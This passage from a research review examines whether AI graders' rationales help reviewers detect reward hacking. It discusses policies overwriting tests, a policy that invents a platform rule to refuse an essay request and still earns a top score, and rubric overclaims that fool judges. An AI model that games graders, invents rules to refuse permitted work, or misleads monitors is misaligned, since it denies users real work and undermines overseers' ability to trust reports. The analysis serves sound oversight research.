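| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Grader's reasons that praise one response without comparing the two | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Rewarding only verdicts made the rationales harder to check. They increasingly contained vague claims, such as "the code has a logical error", that didn't identify where the error was. Adding the reward for reasons reversed this, although the gain was small on creative writing, which was measured on a separate test set.

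It's less clear that the combined reward made rationales more faithful, because that reward measures whether a grader gives the reasons a person would give. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the grader learned to write good reasons and then reach verdicts that contradicted them. The combined reward penalizes wrong verdicts, but a grader could still choose a response for its surface features and then list reasons an expert would accept. Its rationales would be more reassuring without revealing more about how it grades. The higher accuracy suggests that the training improved how the graders choose as well as how they explain their choices. Changing cues and retesting the trained graders would test faithfulness more directly.

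### Faithful and true are different properties

An unfaithful critique can still help a reviewer with a single output, as Fok and Weld argued, but it can mislead the reviewer about the grader. Suppose a grader marks down the program with the overwritten tests because the program is short, but writes that line 12 redefines `run_tests()`. A reviewer might conclude that the grader penalizes overwritten tests, even though a longer program with the same exploit might get a 9.

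A faithful rationale can also be false. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of AI graders for agents that use websites, describes an agent that repeatedly failed to filter a page and then claimed success. The grader wrote that the agent had applied the filter, and passed it. That claim probably led to the verdict, so the rationale was likely faithful. A reviewer who looked at the page would see that the claim was false and could work out how the agent had misled the grader. This makes the rationale more useful for finding gaming than Claude's remarks about the debt ratio, which were accurate and would pass any check.

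A grader's score sometimes differs from the reference score because the grader applies a different standard. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, describes a grader that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents by penalizing a procedural habit that the reference reward ignored. If the rationale named the habit, developers could decide whether it should affect the score.

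### Features that a policy could exploit

Planted labels are an imperfect stand-in for gaming because the researchers attached them to the outputs, and a policy normally can't edit such labels. A policy can, however, change its own output, for example by adding citations, and graders seem much more likely to mention features like these.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave newer graders pairs of answers with the same content, but one answer in each pair also displayed source titles and citation markers. On questions that required several facts, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. Answers with added length but no citations almost always lost, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

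The researchers searched rationales for these wins, and all of them contained words about sources or citations, often describing the decorated answer as better supported or easier to verify. This favors the optimists, because the graders named the feature that drove their choice. But "better supported" also sounds like a good reason to prefer an answer, so it may reassure a reviewer who doesn't check whether the citations add anything. Graders may tend to omit influences that sound improper and state those that sound like merits, but this is only a guess, and Qwen's frequent mentions of ethnicity don't fit it well.

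The mentions are also less informative than a rate of 100% suggests, because rationales sometimes mentioned sources even when the verdict was a tie: about 16% of the time for DeepSeek, 40% for Claude and 97% for GPT-5.5. If these rates hold for all the pairs, learning that DeepSeek's rationale mentions sources raises the probability that the decoration won from 47% to about 85%. For GPT-5.5, the probability stays at about 86%, because its rationales mention sources almost regardless of the verdict.

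Graders can also cite features that barely affect their scores. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) found that DeepSeek R1 praised the vocabulary of literary passages. Moëll then rewrote five of the passages to test how much vocabulary mattered. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points on average, whereas simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8. Five passages are too few for precise estimates, but developers could use the same method on graders, with the rationales needed only to suggest what to test. If many rationales praise citations, developers can remove the citations from a sample of outputs and see whether the scores fall.

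Developers with access to a grader's internal activations can look for the causes of a score in those instead. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) identified activation patterns associated with biased scores. Adding these patterns made the grader score clean inputs as if they contained the biasing cue, and removing them restored normal scores on biased inputs. The patterns also helped predict the grader's failures on three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find them.

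Most of these experiments tested a cue the researchers already suspected, and none trained a policy against the grader. Such training may lead a policy to a combination of features that nobody has thought to vary, and the grader may not be able to describe it readily.

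## What the rationale says once the policy has learned to win

In a training run, the policy changes in response to the scores, and this affects which rationales a reviewer gets to read.

Suppose a policy finds five ways to game its grader early in training. The grader detects three of them, criticizes those outputs and gives them low scores, so training makes those exploits rarer. It misses the other two, praises those outputs and gives them high scores, so training makes those exploits more common. After enough updates, nearly every gamed output uses an exploit the grader misses and receives a favorable rationale. This happens because favorable rationales accompany high scores, even though training never rewarded the rationales themselves.

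This selection argument has three premises:

- Training makes highly scored outputs more common, including those that the grader has scored too highly.
- The grader's text usually agrees with its score, so gamed outputs with high scores come with approving text.
- The approving text is about as convincing for a gamed output as for an honest one.

The policy can exploit the grader's mistakes only if they follow a pattern it can learn. In the coding environment where the policy could overwrite its tests, Wong and colleagues had a second model judge each answer and penalized the policy whenever this judge flagged gaming. They also simulated judges by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A simulated judge that was 70% accurate suppressed gaming at least as well as the real one, which was about 86% accurate before training. The policy could learn which gamed answers the real judge tended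 to miss, but it could not predict the simulated judge's random mistakes.

The argument also applies only to outputs with high scores. Rationales for low-scoring outputs, especially early in a run, may describe exploits that the policy tried and the grader caught. A reviewer could use them to spot what the policy is drifting toward, but not what the grader misses.

### Doubts that don't lower the score

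A grader sometimes describes a fault and gives a high score anyway. Training then favors the output, but the rationale still contains the information a reviewer needs.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI graders on 224 answers from real high school mathematics exams. The graders analyzed each answer before scoring it. Even the best one missed the expert's score by at least two points on 26% of the answers, whereas two human markers never differed by that much on a sample of 50. In two of the paper's case studies, the grader named the student's key error but still gave too many points. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors rose from 29% to 35% when it was told to verify its work explicitly.

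*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in an AI auditor that reviewed research packages containing planted faults. The auditor flagged one kind of fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 packages, it also rounded the overall score up to the acceptance threshold.

Neither study trained a policy against the grader, so it's unclear how often rationales include doubts about high-scoring gamed outputs. Developers would also want to fix this mismatch between rationale and score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests having the grader list its findings and computing the verdict from them by a fixed rule. A critical finding would then always lower the score, which should make the grader harder to game. But training would select against every output with a critical finding, and the remaining gamed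 outputs would be those where the grader had found nothing wrong.

Developers may also lose these doubts by choosing a format that trains better policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, collected outputs and judgments from training runs and had a separate model check whether each critique supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. Putting the verdict first also produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, perhaps because a weak grader's inaccurate critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. A developer who chose the format based on these results would get rationales that defend a decision the grader has already made. Graders that gave the verdict first were also more lenient, recognizing more of the criteria that an output met but fewer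 of those it failed.

### What praise and a failed check are worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a rationale should change a reviewer's mind. In terms of odds, it is

odds(gamed | evidence) = odds(gamed) × P(evidence | gamed) / P(evidence | honest)

Suppose again that a grader has given high scores to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are gamed. The probability that a given output is gamed is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The table uses invented frequencies to show how four kinds of evidence would change this estimate.

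| What the reviewer learns | Gamed outputs (of 100) | Honest outputs (of 900) | Probability of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rationale praises the output | 98 | 882 | 10% |
| The rationale voices a serious doubt | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| A specific claim in the rationale is false | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| The same claim is true | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

The grader praises 98% of gamed outputs and 98% of honest ones, so its praise leaves the estimated probability of gaming at 10%. A reviewer who finds the praise reassuring is making an understandable mistake. Earlier in the run, when the grader still caught most exploits, it might have praised only 20% of gamed outputs, and praise would then have lowered the probability of gaming from 10% to about 2%. The praise can read exactly the same at both times, so the reviewer can't tell from reading it that it no longer helps distinguish gamed outputs from honest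 ones.

Checking a specific claim is much more informative. If the claim is false in 60% of gamed outputs and 5% of honest ones, a failed check multiplies the odds of gaming by 12. A passed check lowers the probability of gaming to 4.5%, but 40 of the 100 gamed outputs would pass. A second check would help less than the first if the same grader mistake caused both claims.

These results depend heavily on how often the grader makes false claims about honest work. If it made a false claim about 15% of honest outputs, a failed check would raise the probability of gaming to only 31%. The AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues studied had roughly that error rate.

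If only the grader's score counts, training puts no direct pressure on the policy to pass the reviewer's checks. The policy gets its reward as long as the grader believes a false claim, even if a person could refute it in ten seconds, so easy-to-check falsehoods could persist for a whole run. But if developers penalize the outputs that reviewers reject, the remaining exploits will be those whose rationales withstand checking. Suppose the claim is then false in only 15 of the 100 gamed outputs. A failed check would raise the probability of gaming to 25%, and a passed one would barely lower it, to 9%. Using reviewers' findings to correct the reward may therefore make later findings less informative, so developers might want to keep some checks out of training.

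### A refusal that scored 9

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what policies learn from graders that write out their reasoning and from graders that don't. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference for quality and called it the gold-standard judge. It scored outputs from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller graders, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores.

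The graders without reasoning learned to output a score directly. The graders with reasoning first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for scores close to the judge's. The researchers used each grader to train policies from three small language models for up to 1,200 steps. They then scored the policies on 1,000 new tasks with both the training grader and the gold-standard judge.

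Policies trained by graders without reasoning eventually earned close to 9 from those graders, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger graders delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point. Ordinary accuracy tests did little to predict this. The largest grader without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a reasoning grader less than a third its size did (87.8 compared with 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but only the reasoning grader produced policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly.

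Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning graders scored well with both judges. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. But once the researchers read one policy's outputs, this no longer looked like a success for reasoning.

In the paper's example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refuses, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It made up this rule to fit the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

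The paper prints the gold-standard judge's reasoning about this output in full. The judge repeats the invented rule as fact, calls the refusal correct and awards a 9. A reviewer could check the judge's main statements as follows.

| Statement in the judge's reasoning | Where a reviewer could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbid a 350-word essay | The user's request and the judge's instructions | False: the rule appears only in the policy's output |
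| The output refuses, gives a reason and offers other help | The output | True |
| Refusing was the right response | The request, once the reviewer knows there is no such rule | False |
| The output contains no adversarial content | The output and the judge's instructions | False: the policy invented the rule that excuses it |

The statement about the rule matters most because the high score depends on it. A reviewer who has the judge's instructions can quickly check it and see that they contain no ban on essays. The instructions tell the judge to give the most weight to whether the output does what the user asked, and to give a very poor rating to anything crafted to win a high score.

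A reviewer who sees the request and the output hardly needs the rationale to notice that there is no essay. The rationale is mainly useful here for showing what is wrong with the judge, which accepts rules when its only source for them is the output. A developer who knew this could test other outputs that cite rules, or give the judge a list of the real ones. A reviewer who relied on the rationale alone could easily be misled, because AI assistants do refuse some requests under real policies and the judge's account of this refusal is coherent.

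The example fits the selection argument well, but it is only one rationale, and it comes from the gold-standard judge, not the smaller grader whose scores trained the policy. The smaller grader probably wrote something similar, since it had learned to imitate this kind of reasoning and also gave the policy high scores, but the paper doesn't include its text. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the strategy, so it can't show how often the judge's reasoning contains a claim this easy to refute.

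The gold-standard judge didn't reliably detect the strategy either, even after the researchers revised its instructions several times and included rules aimed at this specific pattern. They also tested the policy on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics.

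Reasoning may even have made the gaming harder to detect. When the graders wrote no reasoning, the gold-standard judge's scores fell, which showed that something had gone wrong. When the graders had learned to reason from the judge, it gave the gamed outputs high scores too. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning graders without showing them the judge's reasoning, and the resulting policies again scored well only with their own graders. Imitating the judge's reasoning probably gave the graders some of its blind spots. A developer who wants to check a grader with a second model should therefore probably avoid the one whose reasoning the grader learned to imitate.

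### Explanations in the policy's own output

In that example, the judge took its justification from the output. A policy may learn to supply such justifications more often if they help it avoid penalties. Wong and colleagues looked for this by comparing gamed programs from runs with and without a judge's penalty.

The gamed answers included an explanation after the code 5% of the time without the penalty and 29% of the time with it. The policy wrote these explanations, and the judge returned only a number from 0 to 10. The judge had instructions not to treat the policy's comments and explanations as accurate descriptions of what the code did.

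The evidence that the policy learned to persuade the judge with prose is weak. Among gamed answers, the correlation between having an explanation after the code and the judge being right was −0.033. This is statistically significant because the sample was large, but it accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in whether the judge was right. The judge did better when there was prose before the code (a correlation of +0.13), yet such prose also became more common under the penalty, rising from 20% to 37% of gamed answers. Explanations after the code appeared in 16% of answers from runs without the loophole, so they aren't a clear sign of gaming.

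The judge became much less accurate during training, though no single feature explains why. In the three runs where the researchers measured this, its accuracy dropped by 43%. Three judges from other developers, which were not used in training, lost between 30% and 34% on the same outputs. The policy had therefore learned something that misled judges in general. This is stronger evidence of shared weaknesses than the Arena-Hard result, where both judges came from OpenAI.

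Letting the judge reason before scoring improved the accuracy of Qwen3 235B at the end of training but reduced that of GLM 5.1. With reasoning, GLM 5.1 did worse on answers whose comments explained or justified overwriting the tests, and the researchers suggest that it may have become more susceptible to misleading explanations. A judge can reason about what the code does, but it can also reason about the policy's explanation of the code. If it does the latter, the rationale a reviewer reads may largely repeat the policy's argument for its own answer.

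More capable judges generally held up better in training, although all four had performed similarly beforehand. This is some reason for optimism about newer graders. But the policy in these experiments was a small 4-billion-parameter model, and a stronger policy might find weaknesses in a stronger judge.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

An overall score of 9 with a paragraph of praise gives a reviewer few specific claims to test. A rubric can turn the same judgment into a list of separate claims. One rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury in young children, has 16 criteria, including that the answer gives the peak age as 2 to 3 years and that it mentions ligament laxity. If the grader marks either as satisfied, a reviewer can check that against the answer in a few seconds.

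A rubric alone doesn't stop gaming. Liu and colleagues gave their largest non-reasoning grader a rubric for each task, written by the gold-standard judge. The grader's agreement with that judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but policies trained with it still learned to game it. Rubrics do help a reviewer by making individual false claims visible.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured how common these false claims become. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each criterion was met. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers. They called the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects the overclaim fraction:

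overclaim = (1/K) Σ s_k (1 − g_k)

K is the number of criteria. s_k is 1 if the training judge accepts criterion k and 0 otherwise, and g_k is defined the same way for the stronger judge. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy after 600 steps of ordinary training.

| Share of all criteria | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge accepts | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Training judge accepts, stronger judge rejects | 41.5% | 43.4% |
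| Training judge rejects, stronger judge accepts | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The stronger judge rejected nearly half of the criteria that the training judge had accepted. Almost all of the errors favored the policy, as the selection argument predicts.

However, the training judge was already too generous before the gaming became severe. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points over the run. If false claims became more frequent by the same proportion, finding one would multiply the odds of gaming by only about 1.5, compared with 12 in the invented example, and would raise a 10% estimate to about 14%. This comparison is rough because it is between stages of training rather than between gamed and honest outputs, but it suggests that a single false claim from a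 lenient grader is weak evidence of gaming.

The trend is more informative. A developer could have reviewers check 100 randomly chosen criteria that the grader had accepted, then repeat this later in the run. If 29% of the claims were false the first time and 44% the second, the difference would be a little over two standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. Yang and colleagues likewise rely on the two scores moving apart, not on the size of the gap. A constant bias in either judge could produce a large gap, but it couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. A bias that changed with the policy's style could still make the scores diverge, and the stronger judge is also a model that can be wrong.

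The breakdown also suggests that a reviewer with limited time might start with criteria that demand substance, such as comparing two things or stating a limitation, instead of checking whether an answer is well organized. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of formulaic structure with little content. To prevent this, the researchers randomly left out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy couldn't count on any particular one being rewarded. Leaving out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. It also reduced the overclaim fraction from 37.3% to 29.5% on science and from 40.4% to 37.2% on medicine. The gains were largest on the criteria that demanded substance, which suggests that ordinary training had weakened performance on these most. Nearly all of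 these results come from a single run per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Some of the overclaims may have arisen because the training judge graded all the criteria for an answer at once. Zhang and colleagues found that this made a small judge more likely to accept criteria, especially those in the first part of the rubric, but affected a larger judge much less. Grading each criterion separately takes more calls to the judge but may produce fewer false claims. A bare "satisfied" also leaves the reviewer to find the relevant passage. If the grader had to quote the sentence that meets each criterion, a reviewer could easily see when it had nothing to quote.

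## Do readers of written explanations tell right verdicts from wrong ones?

The selection argument assumes that readers find a grader's praise about as convincing for a gamed output as for an honest one. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by showing people explanations that language models wrote for both right and wrong answers.

An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to a reviewer's situation. Its 58 participants, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of chatbot answers and voted for the better one. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, writing a short explanation before each verdict. When a participant's vote differed from GPT-4's, the interface showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

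The 34% figure doesn't show whether people who changed their votes were correcting bad judgments or abandoning good ones. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time, so a person who disagreed with GPT-4 may well have been wrong. Suppose GPT-4 was right in 50 of 100 disagreements and 34 people changed their votes. Those changes could all have been improvements or all mistakes, and the reported figure would be the same. Zheng and colleagues didn't score the changed votes against correct verdicts, and they had no comparison group that took a second look without help or that saw GPT-4's choice without its reasons.

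"Reasonable" is also an easy standard to meet. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 compares two answers about business etiquette in Japan and prefers whichever comes first, explaining each time that the winner is more detailed and covers a wider range of topics. Someone who saw either explanation alone could fairly call it reasonable. In another example, which asks how many whole numbers satisfy an inequality, GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently. Its explanation instead copies one answer's working, including the mistake of counting 20 whole numbers from −14 to 4 when there are 19. A reader can check that claim by counting, but has no comparable way to check whether an answer is "more detailed".

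### Adding an explanation to a right or wrong answer

Later experiments used answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, and varied whether people saw an explanation.

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no factual questions each. An AI assistant answered every question and was wrong half the time. Each participant saw right and wrong answers in four formats: with an explanation, with links to sources, with both, and with neither. The researchers produced explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, so the text resembles what a fooled grader might write.

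Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten law-school admission questions of the kind Bansal and colleagues had used. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly. Twenty students saw only its answers, another 20 saw its answers and explanations, and 20 saw its answers with explanations people had written for the Bansal study. The remaining 20 saw the probability the model gave to each option.

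In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each listing and was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw its reasons.

In the table, a hit is again a rejected wrong answer, and d′ and c again pool all participants. Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong answer as caught only if the student also picked the right one. Students may therefore have rejected more wrong answers than the figures show, so the table gives no d′ for that study.

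| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
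| | Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Answer only | 62.5% | at least 27.5% | | |
| | Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | at least 47.5% | | |
| | Answer and human-written explanation | 68.3% | at least 36.2% | | |

On the factual questions, explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. d′ was negative because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. Explanations moved d′ slightly toward zero and changed c more. Sources improved d′ by about half a point and changed c little.

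Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the ratings gave no sign that readers could sense a bad rationale. This is good support for the selection argument's premise, at least for questions on which most people have the wrong hunch. Explanations could also leave a reviewer with little reason to open the program, because they reduced participants' interest in asking more questions. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, an explanation cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

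In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, as Mishra and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. But the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the AI was right on three listings out of four, greater agreement alone would raise accuracy. The researchers therefore warn against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

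Some participants in the same experiment saw two additional verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. The extra verdicts led people to accept good advice more often but to override bad advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as proof that the AI was right, but the researchers had selected the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. A rationale that lists several satisfied criteria could give a reviewer similar false reassurance, since the grader may miss the same problem when judging each criterion.

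### When explanations helped with wrong answers too

On the law-school questions, by contrast, students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI alone.

This probably reflects better judgment and not just a change in willingness to agree. Students with explanations rejected at least 47.5% of the wrong answers and only 10.8% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of at least 1.17. Students without explanations rejected 37.5% of the right answers, so to match that d′ they would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong ones while correcting only 27.5%, which seems unlikely.

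The result still needs to be replicated. Each group had 20 students and four wrong answers to correct. Students who read the explanations made 38 of 80 possible corrections, compared with 22 of 80 in the other group. All 38 depend on the same four explanations, and the flaws in a different four might have been harder to spot. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the differences in corrections and in overall accuracy. One of these is probably a copying error, so it is unclear how strong the evidence on corrections is. Even at face value, students who read the explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

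Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. One hundred other students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Students who read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups were just short of significant (p = 0.055), and the probabilities came from a different model, so this is weak evidence that explanations did harm, but fairly good evidence that the gain on law-school questions doesn't extend to every task.

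Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. A law-school question contains all the facts needed to test an argument about it, and both the question and the argument are in words. A reader testing an explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn sentences back into shapes, and one testing an explanation of a factual question or a car price needs information from elsewhere. Essays that have to follow written instructions are more like the law-school questions, while research reports are more like the factual ones.

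But the task can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question and found that explanations made people more likely to follow wrong answers. The new experiment reused their human-written explanations, which helped much less than ChatGPT-5's. The human-written ones were short and meant to persuade. ChatGPT-5 was explaining answers it had chosen itself and may have shown more of its reasoning, which would give readers more chances to notice a bad step. If so, the reasoning a grader used to reach a score may help a reviewer more than a polished argument for that score.

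The readers and their incentives also differed. The students earned 10 shekels for every correct answer, while participants in the other two experiments received a fixed fee. Participants answering factual questions spent about a minute on each. When the AI's answer was wrong, adding an explanation raised the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.05 minutes, and adding sources raised it to 1.39. Jain and colleagues found that a bonus did little to protect people from an AI's mistaken reasoning, so motivation alone probably doesn't explain the students' success. Their training in formal reasoning may have helped more.

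### Errors that are visible in the text

An explanation can contain evidence against its own conclusion. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found contradictions in three of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers. According to one of these explanations, more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gives Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Dividing the first number by the second gives about half.

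People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't, so visible errors did help. Several participants wrote that the response about Brazil was logically inconsistent, and one explained that the true share was closer to 50%. But people still usually accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The comparison is rough because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

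Layout might make errors easier to spot. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 write its reasoning in six formats and kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six. They planted a single error in some of the write-ups. Fifty participants each read one problem in every format and either picked the faulty step or answered that there was no error. At the end they chose the format they liked best.

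| Format | People who preferred it (of 50) | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

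The most popular format, which puts a plan before the solution, was among the worst for finding errors. People found 57% of the planted errors in this format, compared with 95% in plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan may draw readers' attention to whether the approach makes sense and away from the correctness of each step. For similar reasons, a grader's rationale that opens with an outline of its evaluation could look more thorough and be harder to check.

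Lim and colleagues describe a mismatch between what people prefer and what helps them, but the preferences were close. Plain reasoning received only two fewer votes than the planned format, and people rated plain reasoning the easiest to understand and the format they would rely on most. The mismatch is clearer for the series of smaller problems, which more participants chose as best for critical evaluation than any other format, although it produced the most false alarms. These figures are imprecise because each participant judged each format once and only some of the write-ups contained an error. The difference between false-alarm rates of 20.8% and 7.7% may be three people. For the two formats at the bottom of the table, the researchers also put errors in a set of factual questions that they left unaltered for the other formats, so the results are not fully comparable.

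Ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a new format helps reviewers catch errors. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a reasoning format designed for human readers. The model divides its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, the premises it uses and a partial result. A reader can click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depends on, which addresses a real difficulty, because nobody can check a step without knowing what it depends on. A reader can also correct a step and have the model redo everything after it. The format did not make the model less accurate on mathematical problems, and users found it significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But these ratings don't show that readers catch more mistakes, since people also thought highly of the formats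 in which Lim's participants missed errors or imagined them.

### Reviewing an agent's work

A planted arithmetic error is in a particular line of the text, but many of the mistakes that matter in longer tasks are things the model failed to do, so they don't appear in the text.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that operates a web browser and records each action with an explanation. Each study had 12 participants, all employed by a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only half of the participants who encountered this error noticed it, and none of them reached the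 right figure.

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with the help of three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps shows that the agent chose a good approach, but it may still have carried out some of them badly. A reader who is told "The structure is clear and the run reports no failures" could make the same mistake about the program with the overwritten tests.

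The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements, with links to the relevant actions and screenshots, and compared it with the agent's ordinary record. Participants saw 24 wrong results and 24 correct ones with each interface. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary record to 77.1% with the new interface, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. The averages they report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two correct results with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

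With the new interface, people who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Those who missed one were more confident that they were right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Both differences are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. But the interface could plausibly have raised confidence, because it put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, including those it hadn't. A grader that wrote "satisfied" beside each criterion would present its mistakes in the same way.

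### Answers that were wrong by accident

None of these studies trained a policy against the grader whose explanation people read. Most of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by a model. The rest were errors that researchers planted or answers they knew were false and asked ChatGPT to defend.

The studies therefore probably overstate how much explanations help readers catch gaming. Explanations seem to have helped most when readers could follow the reasoning and find the bad step. If the selection argument is right, rationales for gamed outputs late in training may contain fewer bad steps and more statements that are true but irrelevant. But the invented platform rule in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was easy to refute, so training against a grader doesn't always produce explanations whose flaws are hard to spot.

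The experiments that compared answers with and without explanations also had an unusual share of wrong answers, from 25% to 50%. A reviewer early in a training run may see far fewer gamed outputs and have less reason to be suspicious. Late in a run that has gone badly, almost every output could be gamed, and the reviewer might start to see the policy's habits as normal.

### Seeing the verdict first

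In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this order turns review into rubber-stamping, because people anchor on the machine's proposal and, under time pressure, tend to believe it instead of looking for problems.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the order was reversed, and people voted before they saw GPT-4's judgment. In 41% of disagreements, they called the judgment reasonable but kept their own vote. People who already have an opinion can apparently find a rationale reasonable without accepting its verdict, but a reviewer who has only the rationale has nothing to compare it with. The experiment had no group that saw the judgment first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

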